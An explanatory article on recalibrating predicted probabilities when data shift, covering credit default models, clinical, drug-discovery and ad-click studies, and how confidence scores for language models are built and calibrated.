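Machine-learning researchers call this assumption covariate shift with posterior drift. Factorizable joint shift is a special case, and so is scaling if no PD reaches 100%. But the assumption doesn't determine φ, since every map in the table above is increasing. The lender needs a further assumption, such as that the AUC has not changed.

Quasi moment matching puts this into practice. Like the procedure of Pomazanov and Berezhnoy, it matches both the average PD and a measure of ranking. In the version in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), the PD is a logistic function of the credit score, as in the scorecards that Jung and colleagues describe, with intercept α and slope β. The lender finds α and β by solving two equations. With n borrowers in order from riskiest to safest, the equations are

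(1/n) · Σᵢ PDᵢ = target default rate

Σᵢ (1 − PDᵢ) · (PDᵢ/2 + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ PDⱼ) / (Σᵢ PDᵢ · Σᵢ (1 − PDᵢ)) = target AUC

The left side of the second equation is the implied AUC. Its numerator is the expected number of defaulter-repayer pairs in which the defaulter had the riskier score, with ties counting half, and its denominator is the total number of defaulter-repayer pairs. The lender measures the target AUC on past loans. In the two-grade example, matching both targets gives PDs of 2.6% and 26.6%.

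The method prevents recalibration from making the model look better at ranking, but the real AUC can change with the mix of borrowers. If the lender in the example stopped lending to the risky grade, all remaining borrowers would have the same PD and the AUC would fall to 0.5, even though the model had not changed. In a small back-test on agency ratings, Tasche (2012) found that keeping the ranking measure fixed performed poorly, and that multiplying odds by a constant did better than multiplying PDs by a constant.

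### The choice in a portfolio of 17 grades

Tasche (2025) compares these methods on an example with 17 rating grades, in which the default rate rises from 1% to 5%. The base-rate correction misses both targets, giving an average PD of 6.0% and raising the implied AUC from 0.802 to 0.930. The AUC-matching methods give an average PD of about 5% and an AUC of about 0.80.

As in the previous section, the cause is that the new portfolio doesn't have the mix of grades that label shift would produce. With that mix, the implied AUC would also have stayed the same. An average above 5% means that the portfolio is weighted more towards the risky grades than it would be under label shift.

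The two-grade example shows the same effect. If 166 of the 1,000 borrowers are in the risky grade, correcting from 1% to 5% gives an average PD of 6.0%, and the implied AUC rises from 0.727 to 0.755. If only 100 are in the risky grade, the average is 4.6%. A lender can therefore treat an average far from the target as a warning that either label shift does not hold or the target is wrong.

The spread of the PDs can affect a bank's required capital. Suppose, as a simplification, that the capital for each loan is proportional to the square root of its PD. In the first table, adding four percentage points to each PD would then require 14% more capital than multiplying each PD by five, although both maps predict 50 defaults.

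In the 17-grade example, the base-rate correction makes two errors that affect required capital in opposite ways. The average PD of 6.0% is too high, which raises the requirement, but the PDs are also spread too widely, implying an AUC of 0.930, which lowers it. A bank that noticed only the first error might lower all its PDs until they averaged 5%. It could then hold too little capital, because the PDs would still imply that the model separates good borrowers from bad ones better than it ever has.

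Data on the new borrowers' features can't show which assumption is right. Tasche (2022) mentions a rule of thumb that covariate shift is the more natural assumption if the features cause the outcome, and label shift is if the outcome causes the features. Diseases cause symptoms, so the rule favours label shift in diagnosis. Loans fit neither pattern well, because a low income can cause a default, but a missed payment on another debt may be a sign that trouble has already begun.

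### When the old score leaves something out

Under every assumption so far, two borrowers with the same old PD also get the same new PD. That can be right for both only if the old score still carries all the information in the features that is relevant to the outcome. Statisticians call this condition sufficiency. At the time of use, for every set of features x with old score s(x), it requires

P(default | x) = P(default | s(x))

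Tasche (2021) points out in *Calibrating sufficiently* that the true PDs for a period are always sufficient in that period. They remain sufficient after label shift or factorizable joint shift, because each new PD can be calculated from the old one without using any other feature. They may not remain sufficient after other kinds of change.

Suppose salaried and self-employed borrowers with an old PD of 2% used to default equally often. A downturn then hits small businesses, and the true PDs become 3% for the salaried borrowers and 10% for the self-employed. If the two groups are the same size, the best possible map turns 2% into 6.5%. The new PD is calibrated, because 6.5% of all borrowers with that score will default, but it is 3.5 percentage points too high for the salaried borrowers and 3.5 too low for the self-employed.

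The Brier score includes a penalty for this, the grouping loss. It is the average squared difference between the true probability of each case and the average true probability of all cases with the same score:

grouping loss = E[(P(default | x) − P(default | s(x)))²]

In the example it is 0.035², or about 0.0012. A reliability diagram cannot reveal it, because the diagram compares only averages at each score.

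Refitting the map on newer outcomes doesn't remove the problem. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also work on one score per borrower, so they would still give both groups 6.5%. The lender has to use the missing feature again, either by calibrating the two groups separately or by training a new model.

Sufficiency can also fail before anything changes, because a real model only approximates the true PDs and may give the same score to borrowers with different risks. Tasche (2021) notes that the usual practice of building a score and then calibrating it loses accuracy unless the score rises strictly with the true probability.

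### When covariate shift does harm

A map that does not account for differences between groups can still be useful. A lender needs only stable conditional calibration if it does not need the right PD for every individual. Covariate shift can make even this condition fail by changing which cases have a given score, as when the chatbot in the earlier example received more legal questions.

The same happens to the lender that maps an old PD of 2% to 6.5% if the self-employed grow from half to 80% of borrowers with that score. The default rate at that score becomes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% = 8.6%.

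More generally, let w be the share of the first group at a score, and let r₁ and r₂ be the default rates of the two groups. When the share changes from w to w′,

change in the default rate at that score = (w′ − w) · (r₁ − r₂)

The change is zero if the mix at that score stays the same or if both groups have the same risk. So the overall mix of borrowers can shift a lot without harming calibration, but even a small shift among borrowers with the same score can matter if the groups' risks differ widely.

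Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove the general result in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the share of positive cases at a score stays the same if and only if the average true probability of the cases with that score stays the same. This is a weaker requirement than the population staying the same.

They illustrate it with a case in which calibration stays the same as the inputs shift. The inputs x follow a bell curve whose centre moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The true probability of a positive outcome is 1 − 0.5·|x|, and the model's score is 1 − 0.25·x². Inputs of −1 and 1 both have a score of 0.75 and a true probability of 0.5. The shift makes inputs of 1 more common than inputs of −1, but a calibrator that maps 0.75 to 0.5 is correct both before and after the shift.

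The condition is hard to check because it depends on the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues estimate them by adding a second output to the classifier and training it on the old cases. The second output can help only to the extent that it captures differences between cases that the score misses.

An analyst who can observe how the mix has changed can also reweight the cases used to fit the calibrator. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) weights each old case by the density of its features in the new data divided by their density in the old data. In the loan example, self-employed borrowers go from 50% to 80% of those with the score, so each gets a weight of 1.6, and each salaried borrower gets 0.4. The weighted default rate is 8.6%, the correct rate for the new mix.

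Weighting the old cases works in theory for any covariate shift in which the old data include every kind of case that appears in the new data. But with many features, the estimated calibration error can vary widely from sample to sample. The weights can also become very large when a kind of case was rare in the old data, so that a few old cases determine the calibrator.

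## How well do recalibrated models hold up on later data?

A lender can't know in advance which of the assumptions in the previous section will hold, but researchers can test recalibration on past data. They fit a calibrator on older cases, apply it to newer ones and compare the resulting probabilities with the outcomes. In these tests, recalibration helped most when the original probabilities were far off, and it often made nearly correct probabilities worse.

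### One constant for LendingClub loans

The LendingClub audit by Shoeibi and colleagues shows how much a single constant can correct. They trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models on 134,804 loans from 2013, then applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked the 2016 loans about as well as loans held back from 2013, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.66 for 2016 and 0.61 to 0.65 for 2013.

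The probabilities were much too low. ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081, close to the 7.7-percentage-point rise in the default rate. Shoeibi and colleagues then added the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction so that the average probability matched the 2016 default rate. ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.029, a reduction of 64% to 93%.

The random forests also had a calibration slope of about 0.64 on the 2016 loans, which means their probabilities were too extreme, and a constant can't correct that. But the slope was already about 0.58 on the 2013 loans, so drift didn't cause the problem.

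The correction used the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would learn only after the loans had ended. Before then it would need a forecast, and any error in the forecast would carry over into the PDs. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average PD and the actual default rate, so a lender that had forecast 20% would have had an ECE of at least 0.033.

The rise in defaults may also be partly an artefact of the dataset, which includes only loans whose final status was known when the data ended. Suppose 100 recent loans include 15 defaults, 40 early repayments and 45 loans that are still running. Leaving out the 45 unfinished loans gives an apparent default rate of 15 out of 55, or 27%. The effect would be smaller for older loans, because more of them have finished. The dataset gives neither the length of each loan nor the date of its final status, so Shoeibi and colleagues could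 not measure the size of this effect.

They also looked for changes in which borrowers default. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than those of the 2013 models on the same test loans, so the older models still ranked borrowers nearly as well. To check whether this comparison would detect a change, they altered some of the 2016 outcomes. The comparison clearly detected only the largest alteration, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for random forests, so it could have missed smaller changes.

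### Recalibrating or retraining every year

A lender has to keep its PDs right for many years, not just once. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared ways of doing this on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, apparently from the same LendingClub dataset. They trained a gradient-boosting model on loans issued before 2010 and followed four policies through the nine years from 2010 to 2018:

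- never update the model
- fit isotonic regression every year on the previous year's loans
- retrain the model every year on the previous three years' loans
- update only when the borrowers' features have changed enough, and use calibration error and AUC to help choose between recalibrating and retraining

They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. The table also shows volatility, the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and ECE.

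| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration cut the average ECE by about a quarter, nearly as much as yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the assumed cost. As expected, only retraining improved the ranking. Part of that gain may have come from more data, because the original model was trained on only two and a half years of early loans.

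Yearly recalibration also made calibration less steady. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that isotonic regression overreacted to noise in a single year's loans. Another reason may be that each map corrects for the previous year's conditions, so it is wrong by however much they have changed since. With only nine years of data, the uncertainty intervals for volatility overlap across all four policies.

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. Its low volatility is weak evidence, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using results from the same nine years. A version with only one recalibration was better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.026 instead of 0.032, but its results were less steady.

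All the updating policies had an advantage that a real lender would not have, because the test treated the outcomes of one year's loans as known by the start of the next. LendingClub loans ran for three or five years, so a lender would have to use older loans or count only early defaults.

### Tests that do not isolate the calibrator

Some studies include recalibration but don't isolate its effect. In *Calibrated Credit Intelligence*, Nayak (2026) trained a neural network and a gradient-boosting model on early weeks of data from the consumer lender Home Credit, then combined their probabilities in a weighted average. Nayak corrected the result with temperature scaling, fitted on later validation weeks, and tested the whole system on weeks that were later still. The system had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.020 to 0.032 for seven other models.

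Nayak did not report a version without temperature scaling, so the improvement could have come from combining the two models, from the temperature or from both. *Incorporating data drift to perform survival analysis on credit risk* (Peng and Lessmann, 2026) also reports good calibration on mortgages with simulated drift, but isotonic regression is one of several components in the model.

A failure on later data can be just as hard to interpret. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) built a model to forecast whether open cases would succeed or fail, and fitted isotonic regression on its training data. On later cases, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, fell by 0.009. Wu attributes the fall to a change in the base rate.

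A change in the base rate does not affect how a calibrator orders cases, so the ties that isotonic regression creates are a more likely cause of any change in ranking. Wu did not report expected calibration error (ECE), so calibration may have improved or got worse. A model's scores also tend to look better on its training data than on new cases, so those data are a poor choice for fitting a calibrator. Wu warns against concluding that the scores cannot be calibrated.

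### Clinical models over a decade

Medical researchers have followed some models for much longer. EuroSCORE predicts the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the model's performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

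The predictions rose because the recorded risk factors worsened, while actual deaths fell. Patients with the same risk factors must therefore have been surviving more often, which is concept drift. Recalibrating once, at the start, would not have been enough. It would have cut the predictions by about a quarter, but by the end the average prediction would still have been about 5.6%, twice the actual death rate.

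Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested repeated recalibration on 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models until 2023. Software monitored calibration continuously and raised an alarm when calibration worsened. A statistical test then compared four options on recent cases: leaving the model alone, changing the intercept, changing the intercept and slope, or fitting a more flexible curve. The test favoured small changes unless a larger one clearly improved the predictions.

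Over ten years, this procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. It kept overall calibration stable but did not always restore the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. Updating sometimes narrowed performance gaps between Black and White patients or between women and men, and sometimes widened them. A single map can help one group while harming another, as in the example of salaried and self-employed borrowers.

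In medicine, too, simple corrections have done well compared with retraining. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting the whole model never did better than recalibrating it, and often needed much more data to do as well. The LendingClub results differed, perhaps because the original model had more to gain from additional training data.

### Larger shifts in drug discovery

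Drug researchers use models to predict whether a compound has a desired property, such as blocking a particular protein. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 sets of laboratory results from a pharmaceutical company and divided each set into five periods. In the main test of calibrators, they trained 25 neural networks on the first three periods and averaged their predictions. They then fitted the calibrator on the fourth period and tested it on the fifth.

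One study compared Platt scaling with Venn-ABERS. Venn-ABERS fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once assuming a positive outcome and once assuming a negative one, and combines the two results. At least one calibrator improved calibration in 8 of the 15 sets. In the others, calibration stayed about the same or got worse.

The benefit was smaller when the compounds in the fifth period were less similar to those in the fourth. Friesacher and colleagues measured this difference from the compounds' chemical structures, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no shared features). The pattern was clearest in the seven data sets that each covered a single drug target. Chemists working on one target often test a family of similar compounds and then move on to another, so the data can change quickly.

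This agrees with what Ovadia and colleagues found when they corrupted photographs, but here the shifts arose from ordinary research. The new chemistry may not have been the only cause, because the share of compounds with the desired property also changed more in the sets for single targets than in the other sets. Fifteen sets are too few to estimate how large a shift a calibrator can tolerate.

### When recent data mislead

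Recent data should be more similar than older data to the cases that come next. Advertising is a good test of this because it is clear almost at once whether someone clicked. Advertisers often bid in proportion to the predicted probability of a click, so they need that probability to be calibrated.

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used 40 million ad displays from ten days in October 2014. About 17% of the displays led to a click. Liu trained logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days, then repeated the test with everything moved one day later. For each test day, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the six hours just before the test period, which for most test days were the last six hours of the previous evening.

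Liu tested three models with two calibrators on eight test days, which gave 48 comparisons, and ran them all three times with different random seeds. Recalibration increased ECE in 16, 14 and 17 of the 48 comparisons in the three runs. In the first run, isotonic regression at best reduced ECE from 0.0098 to 0.0038, while Platt scaling at worst increased it from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

A likely explanation for the harm is that the model's error often changed direction. On the evening of October 28, logistic regression's predictions were 0.71 percentage points too low on average, so the calibrator raised them. The next day, the original predictions were already 0.31 points too high, so the correction would have left them about 1.02 points too high, which is consistent with the doubling of ECE. Small samples are a less likely explanation, because each six-hour window held between 620,000 and 1 million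 ads, and Platt scaling estimates only two numbers.

More generally, let d be the average prediction minus the actual click rate. A calibrator that removes the average error seen in the fitting data leaves

d after correction ≈ d on the test day − d in the fitting data

The correction makes the average error larger if the original errors in the fitting data and the later data have opposite signs, or if they have the same sign but the error in the fitting data is more than twice as large. On October 30, for example, the version of logistic regression trained a day later gave predictions that were 0.58 points too low. They had been 1.34 points too low the evening before, so the correction overshot to about 0.76 points too high, and ECE rose from 0.0108 to 0.0132 with either calibrator.

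Liu tested this explanation by predicting harm whenever the formula gave a larger average error than before. The explanation fit two of the three runs well. The predictions were right in 42 of the 48 cases in the first run, where always predicting no harm would have been right in 32, and in 46 cases in the second. In the third run they were right in only 33 cases, barely more than the 31 from always predicting no harm.

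The size of the original error also matters. In the LendingClub test, the PDs were wrong by 7 or 8 percentage points, so a correction that missed by one point would still have removed most of the error. In Liu's test, the original ECE was only 0.004 to 0.012, and a model's average error could change by that much between one evening and the next day.

For logistic regression, ECE on randomly chosen test ads was 55% to 62% of its value on the first future test day, so a random split would have understated the error on later data. The same model's average ECE rose from 0.0091 on the first test day to 0.0116 on the second, then fell to 0.0082 on the third and 0.0057 on the fourth.

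Liu simulated auctions in which advertisers bid according to the predicted probabilities, and recalibration changed profit only slightly, by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Errors of this size might matter more to a business that uses the probabilities directly, such as to forecast its budget, but Liu did not test that.

### A longer time span can matter more than a larger sample

Liu then varied the length of the fitting window. This analysis excludes the first test day for each set of models, because a longer window would have taken up some of that day's test hours. That leaves 36 comparisons in each run.

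| Fitting window | Median number of ads | Comparisons with higher ECE, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90,000 | 15–18 |
| 3 hours | 280,000 | 16–20 |
| 6 hours | 740,000 | 13–17 |
| 12 hours | 1.86 million | 3–5 |
| 24 hours | 3.83 million | 9–11 |

Lengthening the window from one hour to six gave the calibrator about eight times as much data but hardly reduced the harm, while a 12-hour window reduced it sharply. In the first run, isotonic regression with a 12-hour window cut the average ECE from 0.0076 to 0.0043 for the first set of models, and from 0.0090 to 0.0058 for the set trained a day later.

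To separate the effect of time span from that of sample size, Liu drew random samples from the 12-hour window that were the same size as the one-hour window. Each had about 93,000 ads, or 5% of the full 12 hours. These samples still achieved 88% of the full window's improvement over the one-hour window. ECE rose in 4, 7 and 4 of the 36 comparisons, close to the results with the full window.

More ads from the same hour would add little. If clicks were independent, 93,000 ads would measure a 17% click rate with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, which is already small compared with errors of 0.3 to 1.3 points. But ads shown in the same hour share conditions, such as the kinds of people who are online, so a larger sample measures that hour more precisely without showing what other hours are like. Liu suggests that the number of different hours may be the sample size that matters.

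The reason 24 hours did worse than 12 is less clear. Liu tried each six-hour part of the previous day separately. The afternoon worked best, with harm in 8 of 36 comparisons, compared with 13 for the evening, 15 for the night and 19 for the morning. The 12-hour window covered the afternoon and evening, while the 24-hour window added the two worst parts. But these parts differed in age and number of ads as well as time of day, so we can't tell from this test which difference mattered. Twelve hours may not be the best choice for other data, or even for other weeks of the same data.

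The time span of the data probably matters in lending too. A bank can't learn what happens in a recession from a million loans from one good year, which is why EU rules require long-run default rates to cover bad years as well as good ones.

### Can a check prevent the harm?

One safeguard is to recalibrate only when the model looks miscalibrated. Liu tested this with the six-hour window, applying isotonic regression only if the original model's ECE in the window was above 0.0061. Liu had chosen this threshold using the first set of models, and it worked well for them. For the set trained a day later, the average ECE was 0.0082 with the check, 0.0081 with isotonic regression every time and 0.0083 with no recalibration. Platt scaling every time gave 0.0075, although it had done worse than isotonic regression on the first set.

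The check failed partly because ECE in the fitting window was only weakly correlated with ECE on the test day (about 0.39). ECE also leaves out the direction of the error, so Liu tried other checks that included it. Two of them did better than always using isotonic regression, but by at most 0.0004, which is within the variation between random seeds. These checks still depend on the error in the window continuing into the next day.

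Updating a model only when a check finds miscalibration can work when errors are large and last longer. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospital patients with COVID-19. The models were updated only when their calibration error over the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 0.03. This error was the average gap between the predicted probabilities and a smoothed curve of observed frequencies. Updating reduced it by about 0.10, roughly ten times the typical ECE in Liu's data. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing both the intercept and the slope.

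In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method made calibration slightly worse when the event rate stayed constant, because it replaced correct values with new estimates. When the rate rose or fell steadily, the calibration intercept of the model without updates moved further from zero at each step, while the intercepts of the updated models stayed close to zero.

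## What does a language model's confidence measure?

The default, surgery and click models in the previous section all learned from the outcome they predict. A default model, for example, trains on loans that did or did not default, so its score estimates the probability of default. A language model trains mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its normal output doesn't include an estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Anyone who wants a confidence score has to construct it from other numbers, and different methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

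### Five ways to construct a confidence

The cheapest method uses the token probabilities of the answer. As a model writes, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the final answer has n tokens, an analyst can average their probabilities:

confidence = (1/n) · Σᵢ P(tokenᵢ | the question and all earlier tokens)

Some researchers instead use the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n token probabilities and gives more weight to unlikely tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 99%, 98% and 60%, the ordinary mean is 86% and the geometric mean is 83%.

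Either way, the result measures how predictable the text is, given what came before. Suppose a model mistakenly writes "6 × 7 = 48, so the answer is". The next token will almost certainly be 48, so the confidence will be close to 100% even though the answer is wrong.

An analyst can also average the token probabilities over the whole response, including the working. That average would include the probability of 48 where the model first wrote it, which may have been low. But it would also include many tokens that have no bearing on whether the answer is right, such as a "so" that could have been "therefore".

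Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of the two words:

p(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this check in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and the check is still a common baseline.

These three methods need token probabilities, which companies often withhold from customers (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage requires only text. The model produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text, and researchers have to decide how to interpret it. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked for a whole number from 1 to 10, subtracted 1 and divided by 9, so a 9 became 89% and a 1 became 0%.

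The last method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the most common answer appears. Four matching answers out of five give a confidence of 80%. This takes five times as much computing as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get 100%. On a yes-or-no question, five samples can only give 60%, 80% or 100%.

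No method is best everywhere. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had seven open models grade students' science answers, and stated confidence had the lowest average ECE (0.166, against 0.229 for agreement between samples and 0.235 for token probabilities). But in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on factual questions and found that stated percentages did worst at every level of accuracy.

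### What counts as correct

A loan contract sets the date each payment is due, and the lender's rules define how serious a missed payment must be to count as default. At the end of the year, the lender can therefore tell which borrowers have defaulted.

What counts as "correct" depends on the task and the grader. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) define it as the output of a verifier, which they choose for each task. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code and checks its output. For MMLU, it can compare the first token of the response with the letter of the right option. Xia and colleagues used another language model to judge whether an answer meant the same as a reference answer.

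A calibrated confidence of 80% therefore means that about 80% of such answers will pass that check. With a stricter grader, the calibrated confidence for the same answers from the same model could be 70%.

### Raw errors on maths problems

Maths problems avoid much of this difficulty because the answer is a number. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, tested five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, GSMHard similar problems with larger numbers, and SVAMP simpler ones.

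Even here, measured accuracy depends on how "correct" is defined. The grading software looked for the final number after four hash signs. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had learned to put its answers in a box instead, and Ma and colleagues think this is the main reason its accuracy was lower than in other reports.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B before any recalibration. The two token signals are ordinary means.

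| | GSM8K | GSMHard | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 35.0% | 82.7% |
| ECE, answer tokens | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.169 |
| ECE, whole response | 0.053 | 0.457 | 0.057 |
| ECE, p(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 | 0.099 |

The answer-token confidence barely changed on the harder problems, although accuracy fell by 47 percentage points from GSM8K to GSMHard. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was the accuracy plus the ECE, or 99% on GSM8K and 97% on GSMHard.

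Averaging probability over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens, for every model on every set. Ma and colleagues found that the average probability tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one, so it contains useful information. But some of its success on GSM8K may be a coincidence. By the same arithmetic, the average confidence was about 81% on GSMHard and at most 88% on GSM8K. That range is close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K but far from its accuracy on GSMHard.

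The true-or-false check's results depended on where the question appeared. Ma and colleagues usually put the question in a new prompt, together with the problem and the response. When they added it to the end of the original response instead, the model processed 88% fewer tokens on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, this change lowered ECE from 0.097 to 0.030 on GSM8K but raised it from 0.333 to 0.465 on GSMHard.

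They also tested a signal that takes more computation and requires access to the model's internals. They randomly switched off parts of the network several times and measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens varied. On GSMHard, this signal had the lowest raw error for all five models, including 0.152 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, Ma and colleagues had used 100 labelled problems from each set to choose how much of each model to switch off, so the raw error already reflects some fitting.

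### Recalibration on the same kind of problem

Ma and colleagues then fitted calibrators on one part of each set (700 to 7,473 problems) and tested them on another (300 to 1,319 problems). They applied isotonic regression to every signal, and also applied Platt scaling to p(True) and temperature scaling to the answer tokens.

Across the five models and three datasets, the raw ECE of the answer tokens ranged from 0.028 to 0.725. After isotonic regression it ranged from 0.003 to 0.077, and it was lower than after temperature scaling in all 15 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K and from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.080 and 0.091. In a similar test by Hao and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU from 0.183 to 0.090.

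Isotonic regression increased the ECE in 8 of the 90 combinations of signal, model and problem set, and in all eight the original ECE was 0.055 or less. The largest increase was for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, where the ECE of p(True) rose from 0.055 to 0.076. Noise in the fitting data probably did not cause this increase, because there were 7,473 fitting problems. The four token signals for this model also ended up with ECEs of 0.074 or 0.075, although they had started from very different values. A difference of about seven points in the model's accuracy between the fitting and test problems, which a lender would call a change in the base rate, could explain these results. The model may have seen some of the fitting problems during training.

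For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labelled answers were enough to reduce the ECE of the answer tokens substantially on all three sets. GSMHard needed the fewest because a calibrator learns about overconfidence from confident answers that are wrong. A random sample of 50 answers contains about 33 errors at 35% accuracy, but only about 9 at 82%. Lenders have the same shortage of informative examples when defaults are rare.

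These tests kept the model, the prompt and the type of problem the same. Calibrators often failed when Ma and colleagues applied them to a different problem set or model, as the next section shows.

### When nearly every score is close to 1

The two Qwen3 models show the limits of a low ECE. On all three sets, the ECE of their answer tokens was within 0.001 of the share of wrong answers, which is the ECE they would have had if they had given every answer 100% confidence. Their scores are saturated, meaning that nearly all are so close to the maximum that they hardly differ between answers.

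A calibrator can still correct the average confidence. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.298 to 0.077. But the Brier score after correction was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.210 that would have resulted from giving every answer a confidence of 70.1%, the model's accuracy on the test problems. The corrected confidence was therefore no more useful than the average, which is like giving every borrower the same PD.

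High scores can still be useful to a calibrator. The log-odds of 99% and 99.99% are 4.6 and 9.2, so a calibrator can treat them very differently if answers with the higher score are right more often. Percentages that the model states in its answer are less useful in this respect because they are usually whole numbers, and a calibrator has to give the same result to every answer with the same score.

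Some recent frontier models also state near-maximum confidence for almost every answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models financial documents and asked 41 questions three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5. Sánchez's grader marked 82.9% of the answers correct, but it rejected some correct answers because of their wording. A calibrator could do little more than replace each of these confidence scores with 83%.

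The confidences stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 were more useful to a calibrator. The model was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90, but on only 65% of the 20 answers with a confidence in the 80s. A calibrator could lower the confidences in the 80s and leave the higher ones almost unchanged, but with so few questions the exact values are uncertain.

Saturation also affects the other signals. In the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the stated and token-based scores were above 0.8, and all five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's scores contain any information about individual answers before calibrating them. This is sensible because the ECE after recalibration can be low whether or not they do.

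### What post-training does to confidence

Companies first train a language model on large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then use post-training to make it follow instructions, match people's preferences and solve problems. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training had made the model's calibration worse.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same result for six newer open models. It uses MMLU and takes the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The average ECE rose from 0.062 in the base models to 0.193 after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, although accuracy improved by 3.7 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the ECE further, to 0.220.

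They also found that the models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for p(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". This suggests an easy remedy: present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. A calibrator fitted to one format could also be wrong for the other.

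One possible cause is how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it improved Qwen3-8B's reasoning but steadily raised its confidence. The model's calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

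But confidence can still be useful after post-training. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of post-training on maths problems. Reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence for choosing among several finished answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, gave the best signal for deciding when to stop reasoning early. A score can be useful for such choices and still be badly calibrated, and a calibrator helps most in that case.

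### Reasoning and current frontier models

Companies usually release only the finished versions of frontier models, so outsiders can't test them before post-training, but outsiders can vary how long a model reasons. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored the models' stated confidence. GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Some of the improvement over low effort may have come from more correct answers rather than better calibration.

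The best models in that test scored better than they would have by stating their average accuracy as their confidence on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, as did Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

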